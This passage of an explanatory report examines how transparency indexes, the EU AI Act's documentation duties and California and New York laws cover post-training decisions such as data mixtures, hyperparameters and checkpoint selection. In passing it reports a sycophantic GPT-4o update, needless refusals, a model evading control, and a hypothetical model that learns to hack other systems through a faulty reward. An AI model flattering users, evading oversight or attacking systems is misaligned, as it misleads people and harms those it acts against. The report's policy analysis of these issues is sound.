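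The public would also have to rely on the auditor's summary, which can still be valuable if the auditor is allowed to publish a conclusion that the company dislikes. Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, but thezvi used it to challenge Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. He could not have made that argument from Anthropic's card alone.

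## How transparency indexes score post-training disclosure

Researchers who compile transparency indexes apply the same criteria to every company. This keeps them from picking examples that favour or embarrass one company, which is easy to do when comparing companies one document at a time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. It is the third edition of an index that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has run since 2023.

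### How the index works

Each indicator consists of a question, the criteria for earning the point, and a made-up answer that would earn it. The 100 indicators count equally. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use.

The team asked 23 companies to report on their main model as of May 2025, and seven agreed. The team then researched six more companies itself, with help from an AI agent that searched their websites and documents. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then saw their scores and could correct or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

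The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. The paper gives Anthropic 43 in one place, but only 46 fits the published average.

### The marks for post-training

About 16 of the indicators apply to post-training, though most of these also cover pretraining. The scores below are for Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced.

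| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of acquiring data | Yes | No | No |
| Sources of new human-written data | No | No | No |
| Instructions to the people who produce it | No | No | No |
| Sources of synthetic data | No | No | Yes |
| Purpose of synthetic data | No | No | Yes |
| Methods of processing data | No | No | No |
| Purpose of each processing method | No | No | Yes |
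| How each processing method works | No | No | No |
| Amount of data | No | No | No |
| Share of each subject or type of source | No | No | No |
| Training stages | No | No | Yes |
| Objective of each stage | No | No | Yes |
| Training code | No | No | No |
| Capabilities targeted in post-training | No | No | No |
| Safety measures added in post-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measured effect of those measures | Yes | Yes | No |

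Most of these marks appear in the paper or in CRFM's reports on the companies, but a few are inferred from the totals. Anthropic missed both points for training stages and objectives. OpenAI must have missed them too, because the only two points it earned that Anthropic did not were for other subjects. Google must have earned both, because its points would not otherwise add up to 41.

Google earned six of these points, Anthropic three and OpenAI two, although Anthropic has the highest total of the three companies. Its lead over Google comes from other subjects, such as how people use its models. The overall ranking could mislead a reader who wants to know about training.

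Google earned its points for synthetic data by disclosing substantive information about its post-training. Stanford CRFM records that Google named the Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families as the source of this data. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Google uses models and people to find prompts that provoke harmful behavior, then generates or revises responses to correct that behavior. It also has models talk to each other to produce prompts for reinforcement learning. Google doesn't disclose the number of examples, which the criteria don't require.

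In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic answers both questions about synthetic data with the same sentence, which says that the information is proprietary. It uses that sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* has only "Not disclosed" for both synthetic data questions.

### How little some points require

A company earns the point for training stages by clearly listing them all. CRFM's invented example answer does this in one sentence: pretraining, supervised instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, finetuning for particular subjects and a final safety stage. For the objectives, a company only has to say what each stage is for, such as making the model less harmful. Anthropic named several techniques for Claude 4, including Constitutional AI and training in selected character traits, but did not say what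 the training stages were.

Google lost the point for acquisition methods partly because it introduced its list with "for example", so the scorers couldn't tell whether the list was complete. Anthropic similarly lost the point for processing methods partly because it described them as "including deduplication and classification". The scorers were right to be strict, since a partial list can leave out the most controversial item. But a company could gain either point by editing a sentence, without disclosing any numbers.

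A company can also disclose useful information and receive no point for it. When asked about its training objectives, Anthropic cited an early version of Claude Opus 4 that sometimes answered requests about children in too much detail before establishing what the user wanted. Anthropic's testers worked with the finetuning team to improve later snapshots. The answer explains how a test result changed the training, but it received no point because it doesn't describe the objective of every stage.

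### Decisions that no indicator covers

The index covers only one of the three kinds of post-training decision, the data mixture, and only in part. Its composition indicator requires companies to disclose the share of each main type of data, to one significant figure. The index's hypothetical example lists 40% social media, 30% code repositories and so on, for all the training data together. Post-training data would barely show in such a list, since a billion tokens is less than 0.02% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's 6-trillion-token pretraining mix. A company could earn the point without revealing whether refusals made up 4% or 12% of its SFT data.

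No indicator requires companies to disclose hyperparameters. Companies can earn a point for releasing training code, but the code doesn't have to match what they used internally. They can earn another for disclosing the total computing power used for a model, including experiments, but that total doesn't show which settings they tried.

IBM disclosed more about its costs than it had to. It put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, with $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for hyperparameter searches, the final pretraining run, and post-training, including experiments. Few developers publish what they spend on hyperparameter searches. IBM's figure gives outsiders an idea of how much work a finished recipe leaves out, but it doesn't show what the searches found.

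No indicator covers checkpoint selection. Several concern release, and Google earned a point for explaining that it may test a model internally, then with trusted outsiders, then with a small group of users. Seven companies earned a point for stating when they would consider a risk too high. These indicators cover whether and how a company releases a model it has already chosen. None requires the company to disclose how many candidates it had, how the rejected ones scored or why it made its choice. OpenAI could have earned every point in April 2025 without mentioning that some testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update.

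The index rewards developers for disclosing results, some settings and occasionally purposes, but never the alternatives they considered. A company could score 100 without publishing a learning rate or any discarded run. This may be a reasonable limit for an index that also has to cover energy use, privacy and whistleblowers. But a few more questions would help, such as how many finished models the developer compared and how it chose between them.

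### Open weights without an open recipe

Five of the 13 companies have an open-weight main model. On average they score higher than the other eight, but their scores vary widely. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. (The paper also gives averages of 82.5 and 25.3, which don't match the totals.) The table shows scores for these five and for four companies with closed models. "Data acquisition" covers 12 indicators on where the data came from, and "data properties" covers five on its size, makeup and availability.

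| Company | Open weights | Total score | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | No | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| Anthropic | No | 46 | 25% | 0% |
| Google | No | 41 | 33% | 0% |
| OpenAI | No | 35 | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 32 | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | Yes | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba | Yes | 26 | 17% | 20% |

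Google discloses as much as Meta about where its data came from, and more than DeepSeek or Alibaba, although nobody outside Google can download Gemini 2.5. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each scored 20% for data properties by earning one point, for disclosing the amount of data. AI21 Labs describes nearly all its sources but, unlike in 2024, does not say how much data it used. IBM is the only one of the 13 companies to release training code.

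Meta has also become less open about post-training. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and it lost points it had earned in 2024 for disclosing its training stages, objectives and instructions to people who create data. Developers who build on Llama 4 get the weights but know less about how Meta trained them than they did with earlier Llama models.

Wan and colleagues suggest that scores differ partly because companies have different kinds of customers. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a product on a model and may want to know what is in it. People rarely choose a free chatbot for its data documentation. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so management's choices probably matter too.

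The index leaves out nonprofit developers, so it has no scores for Tülu 3 or Olmo 3. By the published criteria, both would probably earn the points for synthetic data, processing, stages, objectives and code. Olmo 3 would also have a strong claim to the point for replicable data, which requires a list of all the training data and where to get it. Tülu 3 would miss that point because it is built on Llama, whose full training data is not public. None of the 13 companies in the index earned the point for measuring overlap between training data and test questions. Both the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams measured it, though Tülu 3's check covers only its post-training data.

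The index gives no points for anything else that makes these releases unusual. Lambert and colleagues would gain none for publishing the DPO settings that failed or the scores of 14 preference mixtures.

### Percentages instead of yes or no

A finer scale can show differences that yes-or-no marks hide. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) uses percentages to grade the public summary of the model's training data that EU law requires Anthropic to publish. The part on synthetic and other data scored 100% for correctness but 31% for completeness and 26% for clarity. The part on data collected from websites scored 40% for completeness and 100% for clarity. Both parts would presumably have failed a yes-or-no test of completeness, and that result would not have shown readers that one part was much clearer than the other.

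The lab grades the summary by source: public datasets, private datasets, websites, users and synthetic data. It doesn't grade SFT examples and preference pairs separately, so the extra precision doesn't help a reader who wants to know about a particular training stage. A company can score well with the lab by filling in one document carefully, whereas CRFM credits information in any of the company's own publications.

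### What a higher or lower score means

The drop from 58 to 41 may overstate the decline in transparency because the team also changed the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 are new, and the team adapted the other 36 from old ones, often with stricter criteria. In 2024 a company could earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it targeted in post-training. The set of companies also changed, with xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba entering for the first time and all scoring below average.

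The rise from 37 to 58 the year before is easier to interpret in one respect, because *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition. But companies had also begun writing their own reports, and many disclosed new information in them.

Some of the later decline is real. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider, and AI21 Labs and Meta withdrew information they had previously disclosed. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

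A company's score also depends on whether it writes its own report. The seven companies that did average 54, although one of them, Meta, scored only 31. The six that the team researched average 25. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing power and other resources, only companies that wrote their own report earned the point. A low score for DeepSeek may therefore partly reflect the lack of a company report. Missing reports can't explain the whole gap between the two groups, because the companies that wrote reports also published more in general. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as open weights or a change log, they averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

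CRFM has partnerships with Google and IBM, and Klyman joined Google in October 2025. The paper discloses both and says the team had finalized the scores before he started. CRFM also publishes the evidence and the reason for each mark, so anyone who suspects favouritism can check the scoring. That makes the reports on individual companies more useful than the totals, at least for questions about training.

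The December 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's website in July 2026. Wan and colleagues' 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* describes the same edition. They expect later scores for training data to improve because of the summaries that EU law requires, and they have aligned their indicators with the official template. Companies could earn most of those points by describing where their data came from, without saying how much of it they used for SFT or what else they had tried.

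## What the EU documentation duties reach

Most of the companies that Wan and colleagues contacted in 2025 declined to report on their models. Since 2 August 2025, however, the EU's AI Act has required providers to document each new general-purpose AI model they place on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere and offer the model only as an online service.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider has further duties. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, on about 6 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations,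 which is between the two thresholds.

### What Article 53 requires

The main duties are in the European Commission's *Article 53*. A provider must write technical documentation that covers the training and testing process and its evaluation results. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. National authorities can obtain it through the AI Office. Annex XI sets the minimum content, which includes the model's architecture, training process, data, computing power and energy use.

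The provider must also give documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on its model, even if they don't request it. The minimum content, set out in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, mostly covers how to use the model, such as its intended tasks, its licence and the maximum size of its inputs. The only training information required is the type and origin of the data and how the provider curated it. The provider doesn't have to disclose training stages, learning rates or how it chose between checkpoints.

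A downstream company can request more information if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the provider should normally reply within 14 days, but it may protect its trade secrets. A company that builds an assistant for hospitals could reasonably ask how often the model refuses questions about drug doses. It would have a weaker case for asking what share of the training data consisted of refusals, because test results would show the refusal rate more directly.

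The last of the Article 53 duties that bears on post-training is to publish a summary of the training content.

### The documentation form

Companies can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under its *Transparency Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, signatories record everything listed in the *Model Documentation Form* by the time they release a model, and keep older versions of the record until ten years after the release. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

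These are the entries that touch on post-training. The word counts are the form's recommended lengths.

| Entry | What the company records | Authorities, on request | Downstream providers, automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model dependencies | Any earlier general-purpose models that this one modifies | Yes | Yes |
| Training process | Stages, methods, key design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, relevance of different parameters (400 words) | Yes | No |
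| Decision rationale | How and why the company made its key design choices (200 words) | Yes | No |
| Data provenance | Tick boxes for types of source, including user data and synthetic data | Yes | Yes |
| Obtaining and selecting data | Methods, including annotation and the models that generated synthetic data (300 words) | Yes | No |
| Number of data points | Totals for training, testing and validation | Yes | No |
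| Scope and characteristics | Subjects, languages and regions (200 words) | Yes | No |
| Data curation | Cleaning and other processing (300 words) | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power | Total for training | Yes | No |

When the AI Office requests information from a company's completed form, it must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may ask only for items strictly necessary for the task. Officials must keep the answers confidential. The public doesn't see the information unless the company chooses to publish it, which the Code only encourages companies to consider.

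The form includes a sample answer for the training process, and one of its three sentences is about post-training. In it, the developers post-train the model "on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" so that it reflects human values better and gives more useful answers. The sample gives one hyperparameter, the number of epochs, but not whether the developers used DPO or a reward model, how many preferences they collected, or whose they were. It also gives no reason for choosing ten epochs, which an official might want to know because one epoch of DPO did better than three in the Tülu 3 search.

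The sample is only an illustration, and at fewer than 80 words it is much shorter than the recommended 400, so a careful company would presumably write more. But a company with a recipe like Tülu 3's could match the sample's level of detail by listing SFT, DPO and RLVR and stating that SFT ran for two epochs and DPO for one. That would leave out almost everything that distinguishes Tülu 3 from other recipes with the same stages.

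The decision rationale could disclose more, because a company has to explain its choices there as well as list them. The transparency index has no equivalent. However, the recommended length is only 200 words for all of training. Tülu 3 has three post-training stages, each with a data mixture, a set of hyperparameters and a choice of model. Covering those nine decisions equally would allow about 22 words each and leave none for pretraining.

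The company also decides which of its choices are "key" and how to describe them. Lambert and colleagues chose a preference mixture with a slightly lower average score because it did well on instruction following. One sentence giving that reason would tell an official that the team had made a trade-off. The team could also have written, just as truthfully, that it chose the mixture based on test results, but then the official would not have known to ask about the trade-off.

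The entries on data are most useful for tracing where it came from. A company that built Tülu 3 would have to record that GPT-4o wrote many of the responses. Anthropic's system cards mention that other models generated some of Claude's training data but don't name them, so the AI Office could learn which models they were, though the public can't.

The entries on quantity are much less useful for post-training, because they cover all the training data together. The AI Office receives the total to two significant figures, and national authorities receive it to one. Rounding to two figures turns any total between 5.95 and 6.05 trillion tokens, a range of 100 billion, into 6.0 trillion. The SFT mixture in *Tucano 2 Cool* has about 874 million tokens. A company could double or drop a mixture of that size, and the reported total would usually stay the same.

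### What the public summary covers

The training-content summary is the document where the public might learn about these decisions. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary should cover data from every stage, from pretraining to post-training, specifically including alignment and finetuning. But the template doesn't separate the stages. For text, the provider ticks one of three sizes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A single range covers datasets from a small SFT set to Olmo 3's entire pretraining mix.

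Providers have to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same kind that they used. For a model trained on 6 trillion tokens of public text, the cutoff would be 180 billion tokens. Hardly any post-training dataset comes close. A provider could train on WildChat's conversations, for instance, and mention them only in a general description of its smaller public datasets.

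The template has a separate part for synthetic data, which explicitly covers distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The provider discloses whether it used such data, names any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and links to their summaries. If the provider used a model that isn't on the market, such as an internal one, it has to give some information about that model, in some cases including a general description of its training data. For Olmo 3, readers would learn that some of the training data came from Qwen and DeepSeek models, but not how much each model generated or for what purpose.

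It is less clear whether a provider must name a model it used only as a judge. The template excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", and a company could argue that GPT-4o's ratings only enriched the responses in Tülu 3's preference data. But the reference to AI feedback suggests that the Commission meant to include such ratings. When synthetic data comes in a public dataset, providers report it with their other public data, so a company that trained on the institute's public Dolci data would probably not have to name the models that generated it.

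The remaining parts on data sources are similarly general. Providers disclose whether they trained on users' interactions with their models, and describe any data they paid people to label. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have answered "yes" on user data without revealing that it had turned thumbs-up ratings into a reward.

Providers do not have to disclose the data mixture. After weighing disclosure against trade secrets, the Commission left out the "exact mix and composition of data sources" to protect the precise way companies curate data and train models. The part on data processing covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, and excludes data selection meant to make the model more capable.

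These limits make sense for a document mainly meant to help people exercise their legal rights. Knowing the share of refusals in the SFT data would not help a novelist find out whether a company trained on her books. But the Commission also hopes that researchers will use the summaries to assess a model's limitations and risks, and a researcher who wants to know why a model refuses harmless requests would need that figure.

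Summaries for updated models may be more informative. When a new version builds on a model already on the EU market and the two can't share a summary, the new summary needs to cover only the additional training data and link to the original one. If the provider applies the 3% cutoff to that smaller total, it may have to name post-training datasets that would have been too small to list in a full summary. Google released three versions of Gemini Flash within about six weeks in 2026, so such summaries could become common.

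### Reports on the most capable models

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test these models and to assess and mitigate the risks (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The Code's safety and security chapter gives the details. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

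The chapter, published as *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a signatory to prepare a Model Report and give the AI Office access to it by the time the model goes on sale. The company can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. Officials therefore receive this account of the training automatically, whereas they have to request the documentation form. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim version has to justify the release but not describe the training.

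The description of training need only be "high-level". It covers the training method and data, and how they differ from those of the company's other models. That comparison could be useful when a company updates its models often. Google's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash refers readers to the previous model's card for the training data, but a Model Report should explain what changed. It is unclear how much explanation is enough. Google's public report on Gemini 4 Argon, whose title is similar to the Code's term, spends at most two pages on training, so if Google intended the report to meet this commitment, it evidently considers two pages enough.

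Companies have to be more specific about the behavior they want. The report must include the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). An official can compare this with the test results to see whether the model refuses the right things. If it refuses too much, the official still won't know whether a different data mixture could have corrected this.

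Signatories also describe their safety measures and the limitations of those measures. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behavior may make such behavior harder to detect later. Another provision covers developments that affect whether safeguards work, such as a chain of thought that has become harder to read. Anthropic's accidental exposure of the chain of thought to its reward code might fall under that provision if Anthropic found that the exposure had made the reasoning less reliable.

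Under the Code's rules on updates, a signatory must revise the report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code lists further post-training that materially changes the model's behavior as one example. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish the revision and the risk assessment behind it before release.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows how much this depends on what the company already knows. The update made the model much more sycophantic, and the rule could cover such a change if it increased the risk of harmful manipulation. But OpenAI's release tests didn't measure sycophancy, and the staff who approved the update didn't think the change was dangerous. They could have followed the rule in good faith and still released the same model. The Code also requires signatories to describe how they decided to release a model. For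 GPT-4o, that account should have mentioned the testers' doubts, but the Code doesn't explicitly require companies to report disagreement among their staff.

### Three decisions under EU law

Suppose an official wants to know what share of a model's SFT data concerned safety, what learning rate the developers used for DPO, and why they released one checkpoint rather than another. The Tülu 3 paper gives the first two for its own model. The table shows what EU law provides for a closed model.

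| Decision | Must the company record it? | Who may ask? | Does the public learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety data | Not as a number; perhaps in words, if it is a key design choice | AI Office; national authorities through it | No |
| DPO learning rate | Probably not | AI Office, if necessary for its work | No |
| One checkpoint over another | No entry for rejected checkpoints; for systemic-risk models, the reasons for releasing the chosen one | AI Office, which gets the reasons for release automatically | Not necessarily |

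The case for documenting the share of safety data is the strongest. Tülu 3's safety score fell sharply without safety data, so it would be hard to argue that using it was not a key choice. But a company could write only that it included refusals to reduce harmful answers, and officials would then know the purpose of the data but not whether its share was 4% or 12%.

Whether the form covers the learning rate depends largely on the phrase "relevance of different parameters" in the entry on the training process. Engineers generally use "parameters" to mean a model's weights, not hyperparameters such as the learning rate. If the form uses the word that way, the phrase doesn't cover the learning rate. If the phrase covers settings too, the sample answer suggests that a company may choose which ones to mention. Even if a company disclosed the learning rate, the number alone would not help an official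 much, because judging the choice requires the results at other rates.

The form covers almost nothing about the choice of checkpoint, because it lists only the versions a company has released. Model Reports go a little further, because they also cover versions in use. If Anthropic's staff used the stronger early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested, the company's Model Report should arguably describe it. The report would not have to mention a checkpoint that nobody used after the tests, even if that checkpoint had refused half as many harmless requests as the released version.

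The AI Office can request any information beyond the form that it needs for its tasks. This may be the most important power for all three decisions, but an official has to suspect that a better checkpoint existed before asking for its scores, and a company can't hand over a comparison that it never made. The ten-year retention rule applies to the documentation, not to the experiments behind it. The form also doesn't cover the second part of Annex XI, which applies only to models with systemic risk, so the largest developers may have to record more about their safety training than the table indicates.

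Even if the AI Office got all three answers, the confidentiality rules would probably prevent it from publishing them. It could act on them, for example by demanding a correction, but it probably could not tell users that the company had rejected a version with fewer needless refusals.

### Open models and modified models

Many open-weight models are exempt from both documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The European Commission adds that the developer may not charge for the model. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

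None of these conditions concerns the recipe. A company that publishes nothing about its post-training gets the same exemption as the Allen Institute, which publishes its data, code and checkpoints. The Commission argues that open models already provide transparency. Anyone can study how these models behave, but their training is much less transparent. Even with direct access to a model's token probabilities, Zhang and colleagues could barely tell which examples it had been trained on. Developers must still publish a summary of the training content, but it reveals little about post-training.

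Companies that post-train someone else's model seldom have any of these duties. They become providers only if they change the model significantly, which the Commission generally presumes when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission expects few current modifications to meet this threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Even Olmo 3's extensive post-training took only about nine of its 56 days of training, roughly a fifth as long as the stages before it.

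If a company post-trains another developer's model and does not know how much compute the developer used, it compares its own compute with a third of the relevant legal threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, almost three times the estimated compute for pretraining Olmo 3. Few companies other than the leading developers could afford to post-train on that scale.

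Compute is a poor guide to how much post-training changes a model's behavior. Some of the models that Zbib and colleagues trained only on refusals refused most harmless prompts within ten training steps. A company could make such a change to an assistant for patients without having to document it for the AI Office. A high threshold is reasonable because many small firms finetune models and could not easily write the documentation that Google or OpenAI can. Other parts of the Act regulate high-risk systems regardless of who trained the model, but the EU has postponed those rules until at least December 2027.

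A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the new training data. Its record would be almost entirely about post-training, and officials might learn more about those decisions from it than from the record of a company that trained its model from scratch.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That group includes GPT-4o, so the law did not yet require OpenAI to document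 the model when it released the flawed update.

Many companies didn't publish their summaries on time. In a March 2026 article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz assessed five summaries. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a Swiss model that got top marks. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any, though all three had released new models since the duty began. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that large companies can write a good summary if small teams can.

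Anthropic has since published a summary for Claude Opus 5. The AI Accountability Lab graded the part on synthetic and other data as less complete and much less clear than the part on websites. Post-training relies heavily on synthetic data and on examples from paid annotators, so readers probably learn less about it than about the websites Anthropic collected text from.

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. They had to supply their summaries and explain how they follow copyright law. Other companies,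 including developers of some of the most advanced models, received questions about safety, security, external evaluations and post-release monitoring.

As Mondaq describes them, neither group of requests covered data mixtures or the choice of checkpoints. That is understandable at this stage, because a regulator would first want the documents companies are required to have. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU.

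Questions about post-training are more likely after an incident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. The Code requires signatories to analyse the root cause of any serious incident and to report the factors that contributed to the model's outputs. If a model had learned to break into other companies' systems because of a faulty reward, the signatory would have to mention the reward in an honest analysis. The AI Office would then learn about the decision that failed, much as the public learned about GPT-4o's reward signals, but not about the decisions that caused no incident.

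Complaints could alert officials to other cases. Downstream providers have a legal right to complain if they believe a provider has broken the rules, and the AI Office has set up a reporting channel for them. It has also launched a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler notes. An employee who knew that a company's decision rationale omitted an important trade-off could use the tool to tell officials what to ask for.

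The Commission could also change what companies have to record, because Article 53 allows it to amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops, without a new AI law. It could, for example, require companies to record the size of each post-training dataset, or how many finished models they compared before choosing one to release.

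## What US laws and outside audits reach

EU officials can ask a company how it trained its model, even if the public never sees the answer. US states mostly rely on public disclosure instead, but very little of what they require concerns post-training. California and New York require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and a separate California law requires a much wider group of companies to describe their training data.

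| Law | Data mixture | Hyperparameters | Choice of checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, since January 2026) | Not required | Not required | Only how the company reviews catastrophic risks before release |
| AB 2013 (California, since January 2026) | Sources and approximate sizes, not shares | Not required | Not required |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Not required, but regulators may add duties | Same | As in SB 53, but regulators may add duties |

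### SB 53 and the system cards

SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Finetuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.2% of the SB 53 threshold.

A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report has seven items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and none concerns training. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under their safety framework.

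SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists three ways this could happen: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control. Needless refusals and flattery are well outside this definition, so the law would not have required OpenAI to explain the GPT-4o update.

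The safety framework, which large developers must also publish, is slightly more relevant to post-training. It has to describe the company's measures for reducing catastrophic risks and how the company reviews them before a release. A company that relies on refusal training to keep its model from helping with biological weapons should presumably mention that training. But the framework describes a general approach to all the company's frontier models, so it need not include the number of refusals or compare two checkpoints of one model.

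A system card can serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. The law lets companies redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redaction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google leave mixture shares, learning rates and rejected mixtures out of their cards, and they don't have to justify those omissions because SB 53 doesn't require these details.

SB 53 may do more to keep voluntary disclosures honest. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. OpenAI's assurance that its graders don't see the chain of thought could well count as a statement about managing that risk. However, the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI had an undetected error like the one that exposed Claude's reasoning to Anthropic's reward code, its assurance would probably be false but lawful.

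Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Unlike a report under the EU's Code of Practice, it doesn't have to give the cause.

### Training data under AB 2013

AB 2013 applies to generative AI that the public in California can use, whatever the size of the model or company. Developers must post documentation of their training data before they release a system or a substantial modification of one. California *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items for this documentation, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any cleaning and its purpose, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material.

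Some disclosures could help a reader interested in post-training. Developers describe the types of labels in labelled datasets, which for preference data might be "chosen" and "rejected", and give the date they first used the datasets. The law doesn't separate pretraining from post-training, but a dataset first used late in development probably belongs to post-training. Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data, but they don't have to explain its purpose.

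The law lets developers report dataset sizes "in general ranges", which can hide the proportions of the data mixture even when they list each dataset separately. Tülu 3's SFT mixture has 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (about 12%) cover safety and requests the model should decline. If its developers had reported both numbers as "100,000 to 1 million", readers could only have worked out that the share was between 10% and 100%.

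Companies may not have to list datasets separately. An earlier draft of the law called for a description of each dataset, but the legislature replaced this with a "high-level summary". Ervin Cohen & Jessup, a law firm, sees the change as a sign that legislators recognized a company's selection of data might be proprietary. The firm adds that a single summary of all the datasets would arguably defeat the law's purpose. Conventus Law points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism, so companies have considerable room to interpret the requirement as they prefer.

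xAI has challenged California's AB 2013 in court, arguing that it is too vague and threatens trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to comply. *California Assembly Bill 2013*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that legal commentators think their compliance weakens xAI's argument, because it suggests that a company can satisfy the law without revealing anything a competitor could use. If the commentators are right, the required documentation is also unlikely to reveal much about the data mixture.

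### New York's power to ask for more

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers have not yet had to publish anything under it. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and requires the same items in the transparency report. New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. New York also gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

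Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not its models.

The office may consider further reporting or publication duties if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency, a power that California's law lacks in its rules on published reports. It could, for example, propose that developers report the share of safety data in each post-training stage, or whether graders see the chain of thought. Companies might object that some of these details have little to do with catastrophic risk. A rule on refusal data for weapons would be easier to defend than one on the learning rate used in DPO.

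### Annual audits in Illinois

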